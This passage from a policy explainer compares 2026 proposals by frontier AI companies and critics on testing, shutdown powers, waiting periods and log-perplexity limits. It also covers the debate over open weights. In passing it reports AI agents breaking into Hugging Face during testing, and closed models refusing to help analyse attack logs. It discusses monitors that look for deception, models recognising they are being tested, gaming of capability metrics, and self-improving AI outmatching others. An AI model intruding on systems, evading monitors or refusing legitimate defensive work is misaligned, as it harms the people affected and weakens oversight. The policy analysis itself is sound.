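It is also not settled which agency would supervise such a body. Google suggests the Department of Commerce, the Treasury or the Department of Energy. Fortune (2026) reported that only the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. If that is right, Google's candidates would need a new law. Congress could probably write one, since the electricity body that Google cites as an example already answers to a federal energy commission.

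### OpenAI's federal testing centre

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and make it permanent. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Under OpenAI's proposal, it would also get faster hiring, access to computers cleared for classified work, and a director who reports to a senior cabinet official.

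Testing would become compulsory only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. A developer would then submit each of its most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

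The law would also set a time limit for each evaluation, though OpenAI does not propose a specific number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from delays at an overstretched office, which are a fair worry after that summer's improvised holds. But it also means a government could make the compulsory test ineffective by underfunding CAISI.

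A company that ignored CAISI's warning would still run some risks. OpenAI opposes giving developers blanket protection from liability, and a public warning would presumably help anyone who later sued. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that nobody had evaluated, although agencies could still use one that had received a bad evaluation.

Besides the release test, OpenAI wants two more outside checks. An auditor would examine each large developer's compliance once a year, and private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically study technical questions such as progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the proposal depends. It noted that policymakers, rather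 than OpenAI, would have to work out many of those details.

OpenAI wants to reach a federal law through what it calls "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes how states would first pass similar laws, which would together work as a national standard until Congress adopts one. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants the state laws to share three elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. His models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He warns against "policy creep" beyond this core and thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

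A month later, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 after its own security incidents had shown how well AI could hack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, it called for mandatory national requirements and pointed to its June blueprint as the way to get them.

OpenAI (2026) wants federal law to displace state laws on the same frontier risks once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the functions that Congress had taken over. If Congress required testing but gave nobody the power to block a release, OpenAI could welcome the law as the national standard it had asked for, while Anthropic would have grounds to defend the states' right to go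 further.

### The plans compared

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It was written for MAP-AI, a research project on public participation in AI governance. The rows below for Microsoft and Meta follow its summary.

| | Who tests | Who may block a release | Audits and who pays | Transparency | Incident reports | Whistleblowers | State or federal authority |
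|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer, plus an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Evaluators review risk reports; public money or a common fund | Safety framework, system cards, six-monthly risk reports | To an agency within 15 days | Anonymous channels; no retaliation | States keep their powers unless federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's plan |
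| OpenAI | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | Nobody outside the company | Annual compliance audit; developer hires the auditor | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings | Compulsory; no deadline given | No retaliation | Federal law displaces state laws on the same risks |
| Google (white paper) | Developer at first; perhaps outside auditors later | No explicit power; developer certifies itself | Annual audit of procedures; developer hires the auditor | Public safety framework, confidential audits | Favours a common system; no deadline given | Nothing in its frontier chapter | Federal lead on national security; no explicit view on preemption |
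| Hassabis (memo) | Standards body with federal agencies | Standards body, once passing is compulsory | Outside auditors assist; industry mostly funds the body | Model cards as good practice | Developers help fix critical flaws after release | Nothing | Federal oversight, leading to international standards |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of licensing | A licensing regulator | No separate audits | Annual reports | Nothing in the MAP-AI summary | Nothing in the MAP-AI summary | A new regulator |
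| Meta | Government receives partly trained models and company staff | Nobody; Meta rejects review before release | No mention of outside audits | Little | Cooperation with law enforcement | Nothing in the MAP-AI summary | Cooperation with the federal government |

OpenAI said in its 2 June blueprint that CAISI should not be able to halt a release. Pielemeier and colleagues later concluded that OpenAI had not addressed the question, but they had worked from OpenAI's policy agenda and Lehane's essay, neither of which settles it.

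Microsoft's 2023 plan is the strictest of them. It called for a regulator to license powerful models and the data centres used to train them. Developers would have had to give notice of large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have had "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving system. Microsoft's more recent statements are vaguer. Its president, Brad Smith, has complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and Nadella praised Hassabis's memo, which does not propose licensing data centres. Neither remark withdraws the 2023 plan, but Microsoft may no longer advocate licensing.

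The heads of xAI and Nvidia have mainly reacted to other people's plans. Musk praised Hassabis's memo but is wary of a joint oversight body, and Huang prefers existing liability law. We cannot tell from these remarks who xAI thinks should pay an auditor, or whether Nvidia would accept any compulsory test.

### The letters to California

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, further safety measures for the most capable AI systems. Anthropic sent its answer on 15 October, and OpenAI sent its own five days later. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes both letters.

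Anthropic repeated much of its June framework. Independent evaluators would get access to a company's most capable models and internal information, and would publish their results. A state-managed fund would pay them, so no evaluator would depend on fees from the company it examines. If an independent review confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, California's attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model temporarily. According to CNA, the letter described the grounds for blocking a model more loosely, as a "serious risk" found by a review.

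The suspension could cover internal use and further development as well as public deployment. A power only to block releases would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. But Anthropic asked for less than it might have in California, where its proposal included a requirement to go to court. In June it had listed that requirement only as an optional check on an overbearing agency.

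OpenAI focused on mechanisms for stopping an AI system. It disliked the phrase "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the emergency, someone might need to halt a training run, isolate an agent, remove its access to tools or the network, or suspend a whole service. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to build these mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. Cloud providers and companies that deploy models would also have duties, based on what each controlled. OpenAI pointed out that a developer cannot always switch off copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers.

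OpenAI also separated two kinds of outside check. Auditors would confirm every year that a company had obeyed the law and its own policies. Technical assessors would examine the evidence that a model was safe whenever serious risks appeared in training, testing or internal use. OpenAI asked California to write the assessment standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that houses CAISI. This request fits Lehane's view that states should not do the technical work alone.

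Anthropic calls shutdown mechanisms "circuit breakers". CNA reported that the company opposes requiring developers to build kill switches for entire models, and prefers to disable one agent or cut off one customer. iXBT, however, reported that its circuit breakers would cover anything from a single agent to the whole model. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic accepts stopping a whole model as a last resort but does not want a law to centre on it.

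The OpenAI and Anthropic letters mostly deal with different failures. If a company's agent started breaking into outside computers during an internal test, OpenAI's rule would require the company to cut the agent's connection at once. Anthropic's procedure requires an independent review, a lawsuit and a judge's order, and the attack might be over before the evaluator had finished. But if the company reconnected the agent a week later and insisted that it was safe, the attorney general would need something like the power Anthropic proposes, because the developer controls the mechanisms in OpenAI's proposal. A court order would be useless, though, if the company had no means of stopping its system, so a sensible law could include both proposals.

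The expert panel Newsom convened went further than either company. Its recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to show that they could shut those systems down, which is close to what OpenAI requested.

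The panel leaned towards Anthropic's position on auditors. It asked California to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The panel also wanted companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours. California's existing limit is 15 days, the same as in Anthropic's framework. None of the panel's recommendations is law, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

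### Common duties and common words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect their model weights, prepare for or report serious incidents, and let an outsider check at least some of their work. Anthropic and OpenAI also support protecting whistleblowers. A legislator could put most of these duties in a bill without losing any of the three companies' support, and states have already enacted many of them. The companies give up little by endorsing duties they already have in California.

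The companies agree much less on what an "independent audit" should be. Under Google's proposal, an auditor would check whether a company had followed its own procedures and report in confidence. Under Anthropic's, an evaluator would check whether the company had judged the danger correctly and report publicly. OpenAI wants both checks, done by separate people. A company could do well on the first check and badly on the second, so two firms that both support "independent audits" may be supporting duties that have little in common.

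The proposals also differ on what "testing before release" means. OpenAI's plan would require companies to submit to testing by a federal office once that office is ready. Hassabis would make testing voluntary at first. Google's white paper proposes that companies certify themselves and give the government early access to certain models. Anthropic's framework requires outside evaluation but doesn't tie it to the release date.

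The differences matter most when the tester and the company disagree. Suppose outside testers conclude that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its developer thinks they are wrong. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer publishes its reply and may release the model anyway. In the first phase of Google's FARO, the developer attests that it followed its own framework and releases the model. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could intervene because of the testers' finding, perhaps by going to court. Hassabis's mature system would keep the model off the American market until it passed.

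## Should AI progress be slowed, and how would a shared limit work?

A regulator with the power to block releases would not necessarily slow AI development, because a company could use an unreleased model internally to design the next one. Since September, companies and their critics have therefore argued about whether developers should slow down together and how anyone could measure a shared limit.

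### The case for a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Sanders compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

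The better argument for a halt, though, is that nobody can see the danger clearly enough to know when to stop. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably work out what dangers a model may pose. If they are right, a regulator who judges models one at a time will sometimes let the developer of a dangerous one continue with official approval. Davidmanheim (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He wants all training to stop until there are agreed rules, because the risk is both high and uncertain.

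The same ignorance makes a halt hard to end. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, pointed out that we don't know how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, even if it would be. Sanders and Casar avoid the need for such evidence by ending their pause when federal rules are in place, but Congress can pass a law before anyone has learned how to control a more capable model. Their permanent ban would still apply to superintelligence, if regulators could recognise it in time.

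A long halt would also delay whatever good AI might do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His forecast is optimistic and he sells AI, but a supporter of a halt has to accept some loss of this kind.

Amodei's other objection, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, applies to a halt in America alone, but much less to a verifiable worldwide halt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation in Amodei's second essay of why Amodei believes companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises to stop if he no longer believes this, but outsiders can't tell what would change his mind without knowing why he believes it now.

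### The case for slowing down

Amodei thinks that whether to slow down depends on what researchers could do with the time, and that they now have models worth studying. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind, which includes running AI companies more carefully, testing models for longer and studying what happens inside them.

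This argument supports a halt almost as well as it supports pacing. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, and researchers could keep studying them while nobody trained anything stronger. His preference for pacing therefore depends on his separate reasons for rejecting a halt.

Some evidence supports his claim that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so other researchers cannot check the estimate.

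#### The three steps of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed starting with embedded evaluators to make the rest of the plan verifiable, because a company has little reason to slow down on a rival's word alone. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to start on voluntary standards while legislators work. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. For this step, he raised the possibility of an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). The steps can overlap, and Amodei concedes that some will be much harder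 than others.

Companies that agree among themselves to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for permission. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He did not name Anthropic (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

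In a September essay, Amodei hoped a slowdown would gain a year or two. In a November essay, he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reported. If only the Americans slowed down, a delay of a year or two would use up their whole lead. His plan therefore needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it cannot get enough computing power. He asks Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

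Some critics accept most of Amodei's account of the problem but object to his role in solving it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the worst outcomes are likely when a handful of unrestrained companies race for customers and investors. But he argues that Anthropic is winning that race and that the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. This is an argument for regulators to set the pace, not for having no limit. Sacks drew a harsher conclusion, that someone who truly believes frontier AI could end humanity should not be running Anthropic.

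### The case against a common slowdown

Zuckerberg expects competition and liability to keep companies careful. He argues that customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment (making AI behave as people intend) will fall behind. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. Zuckerberg also says that Meta uses the "significant majority" of its computing power for products that serve people now, and that other companies could do the same instead of pursuing self-improving AI.

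His approach needs no antitrust exemption or new agency, and each company can act on what it knows about its own models. It works best when the person an AI system might harm is also the customer. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have switched to a competitor. Hugging Face could sue, but liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the kind of botnet Amodei fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, so a company that obeyed every AI law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

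Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common rules for a different reason. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they complain that the company makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They say its September pause in training made it lose ground to competitors. Zuckerberg, by contrast, presents the Muse delay as ordinary good business.

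Jensen Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He and President Trump worry that regulation would help China. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If AI brings decisive economic and military power, coming second is dangerous even if American models are safe, because the United States could lose its ability to defend itself.

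The usual reply, that a country has not won anything if it cannot control the AI it has built, will persuade only people who think losing control is a serious possibility. Huang thinks the danger is small, so he sees little risk in moving fast. Amodei thinks an unsafe American system and a Chinese lead would both be disasters, and wants to avoid both. The two men could therefore agree about China and still disagree about how fast to develop AI.

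### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November Amodei turned his general plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The fullest summary is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

1. Companies would assess the risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
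2. A government agency, or outsiders whom the government had licensed, would test models and audit companies. Authorities could stop the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, following a clear procedure.
3. Companies would admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
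5. Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities. If a model reached a certain level without meeting the matching standards, authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The power over training goes beyond Anthropic's June framework, which focused on models that companies were deploying or already using. It is closer to the court-ordered suspension that Anthropic suggested to California in October.

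#### How the waiting period would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build its successor. He says AI cannot yet build a successor without human involvement, but may be able to soon.

Anthropic is trying out a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. During that period, employees may still use the model for safety and security research once they have judged it safe for internal use. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

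A waiting period has little effect while companies take months to develop each model, since they lose only the first few weeks of the new model's help. It matters more as development gets faster. In an extreme case, AI would reduce all the other work to almost nothing, and each model would have to wait before building the next. A 14-day wait would then allow about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's present rule would therefore do little to slow the runaway process that worries Amodei, though it gives the company practice in keeping a new model out of its own research.

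Even the longer wait would allow a lot of progress. The previous model could keep helping researchers during those 60 to 90 days, and the waiting period doesn't limit how much better each new model may be. A company might also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would make the model "much more capable". The exception for safety research in Anthropic's version needs oversight too. If researchers used a new model to make AI follow instructions more reliably, they would also make AI more useful for research. Someone inside the company would have to decide whether that work was allowed, which is one reason to want embedded evaluators there.

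Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic above supports him on the waiting periods, but he seems to undervalue the fifth principle, which would let authorities stop training. How much the plan slowed progress would depend on where legislators set those standards, and Amodei has offered only an outline.

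Others make the opposite complaint, that he wants the law to hold back his competitors. One critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said that rivals would legally have to wait for Anthropic to catch up. That misreads the rule, because if every company must wait 90 days after finishing its own model, whoever finishes first also resumes first, and the gap between them stays the same. The companies would lose ground only to developers outside the law's reach.

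Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a better objection, which was that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Anthropic's June framework did include ways to restrain an agency, such as making it go to court, but those restraints would matter more if the agency could halt training.

thezvi worries less about an overbearing regulator than about a weak one. He supports risk assessments but thinks that companies could easily write them to satisfy the law without taking them seriously. Anthropic itself, he notes, wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 in California and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

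Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. Common Dreams reported that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have displaced some state AI laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. As a fair test, Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

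### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their second principle is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

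Amodei's waiting period would limit speed, whereas OpenAI's plan would let a company approach the first threshold as fast as it liked, then require it to stop until it met the conditions for going further. Altman and Brockman think those conditions should focus on "monitorability", or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Amodei's fifth principle resembles this second part of their plan, but he would have public authorities enforce it.

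The two OpenAI executives do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They also give governments no specific role, as Diario TI noted in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's June blueprint does not provide a way to enforce a limit either, since under it the federal testing office could not even block a release.

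OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more definite than the new proposal. It suggested an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and raised the idea of capping how much frontier AI could improve each year. Altman called the new proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Without an enforcer, the new proposal leaves a careful company in the position that he and Brockman complain about, holding back without knowing whether anyone else will.

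There is also no agreed way to measure how far an AI system exceeds people or to decide when a model can safely help train its successor, as Business Standard observed when comparing the two essays. Altman and Brockman want to base thresholds on log-perplexity and other evaluations.

### Measuring the frontier by log-perplexity

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued for log-perplexity as a common measure. Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict an enormous collection of text. They then use other methods, such as rewarding good answers, to draw out particular skills. Pachocki thinks that most of the surprising new abilities come from pretraining, so he wants to use log-perplexity to measure how well the pretrained model predicts text.

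Developers call the units of text that a model predicts tokens. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the ones that really came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. Inverting the formula converts a score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the right token. The table shows the results for the values OpenAI reported, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in the field.

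| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

These small differences in score came with large changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them.

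He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit on ability, set as a lowest permitted score, and not to pass it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors look for signs of cheating or deception in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well on stronger models, and he expects those models to recognise more often that someone is testing them. He forecasts that new abilities will appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the limit. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

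A limit of this kind would apply to progress from any source, while a waiting period restrains only the contribution of new AI models. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests a larger role for automation, but METR studied a different company and was not measuring log-perplexity. If Pachocki is right, a waiting period would have done little to slow OpenAI this year.

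#### Why the scores are hard to compare

Companies use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so two models that predict equally well can get different scores. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 (the sum in the formula before dividing by N). The first model's tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens, so the model scores 200 / 250 = 0.80. The second model's tokeniser cuts it into 350 tokens, so that model scores 200 / 350 = 0.57. Under an agreed limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop while the first could carry on.

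Davidmanheim's main criticism is that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look significantly closer to any fixed limit, because Anthropic's tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees answered that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting the scores was easy. Davidmanheim replied that a company acting in good faith would not leave others to explain why its rule needed adjusting. Pachocki did say that comparing companies was difficult, though he mentioned their different datasets and not their tokenisers. The omission is odd, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, especially since he publicly asked for comparable measures.

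Dividing by the text's length in bytes, the units computers use to store it, would solve the tokeniser problem. If the passage in the example were 1,000 bytes long, both models would score 0.20 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested something similar. His company also showed that two developers can compare models directly when they share both a tokeniser and a test. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

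Every company would need to test its models on the same text, but OpenAI's figures come from its private code, which outsiders cannot inspect. If the text were public, companies might train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their models would then predict it unusually well. Some trusted body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test. Even then, a company that trained mostly on code would do better on a code test than one that trained mostly on novels.

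#### What the score leaves out

No choice of text or unit would capture improvements made after pretraining. As Pachocki acknowledges, a model can answer much harder questions if it reasons for longer, but its pretraining score stays the same. A limit on log-perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi points out that the company's scores barely changed in that time, so nearly all the progress came from reasoning and other later training.

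He also doubts that the score of 0.76 by itself explains the sudden success in mathematics, because everything about the models was improving at once. Pachocki adds that text is partly unpredictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach it, he expects smaller improvements in the score to accompany larger gains in intelligence. If the limit were lowered in equal steps, each step would then allow a larger jump in ability than the last.

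A company could also try to stay within the limit by making its model's score worse. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily raise a model's log-perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim considers log-perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but he agrees that a company could easily do it by sabotaging the model's performance on one dataset.

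thezvi still calls the measure useful and wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Even if nobody could compare them between companies, they would show whether each company was speeding up. Amodei has welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, but Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do and, according to thezvi, has not named a specific alternative.

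Stein-Perlman would rather restrict research than finished models. If companies may not train a model past some threshold but can keep discovering better methods, they will accumulate improvements that could be used as soon as the limit is lifted or someone steals them. He prefers caps on computing power, with delays before deployment as his second choice. But an employee of METR, defending OpenAI's metric in a personal capacity, raised a weakness of such caps. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, so a company could stay under a fixed cap and still train a better model every year.

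## Why do open-weight and smaller developers object?

Many of the powers the companies propose, such as restricting a model already in use or cutting off a customer, work only while the developer controls the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control at release, and many who do so think this makes the public safer. Smaller firms also worry about the cost of complying with rules their largest competitors helped write. Some people in both groups say that Anthropic and OpenAI are using safety to protect their businesses.

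### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). One option was sanctions on Chinese laboratories that officials accused of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's answers).

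Twenty-five companies and other organisations published a letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, as well as smaller model developers such as Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Reflection and Arcee AI, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. They argued that open weights let universities and start-ups build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and allow many outsiders to look for flaws.

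The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer cannot control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace. They still asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They could accept much of what Amodei wants if a laboratory test counts as demonstrating harm, but not if somebody has to be hurt first.

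Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's positions are compatible because the letter opposes a ban but does not oppose testing. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, became a founding member of an alliance for open models that Nvidia launched the following Monday, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

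Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign the letter. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter, and his main disagreement was with the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and an exemption for weaker ones.

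### Concentrated control as the danger

On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg made a much longer case for wide access in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that because people want incompatible things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', however carefully its makers aligned it. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and institutions have capable AI and keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, they would have an unfair advantage even when they were in the wrong, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

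He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

This is a serious objection to some of the plans. A regulator that could block a release but not internal use would leave a powerful model in the hands of one company, which is what Zuckerberg fears. Amodei's November principles would cover internal use too, but by giving the state more power.

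Computer security is a harder test than the lawyer example, because courts have judges and rules. Zuckerberg expects that if everyone has strong AI, defenders will find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. The aftermath of the July break-in gives him some support. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself.

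Zuckerberg's argument is weaker for biological risks. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents for judging this risk. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. But by then nobody could recall the weights of a model that had already helped someone cause harm.

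The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control these systems. On control, Zuckerberg argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so wide adoption would mean that companies had solved alignment. But adoption would show only that the agents were useful and seemed trustworthy, and people have adopted many products whose faults were discovered later.

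Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. A system with 1% of the world's computing power would then outmatch the other 99%. He proposes building enough data centres that companies can keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of their capacity to people's own goals. But in his example people already have 99% of the capacity and are still outmatched. The balance would survive only if the improvement spread quickly, or if several laboratories achieved it at about the same time, a possibility he mentions.

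Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejected the whole approach as a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to help bring about a pause.

#### Partly trained models and the cost of delay

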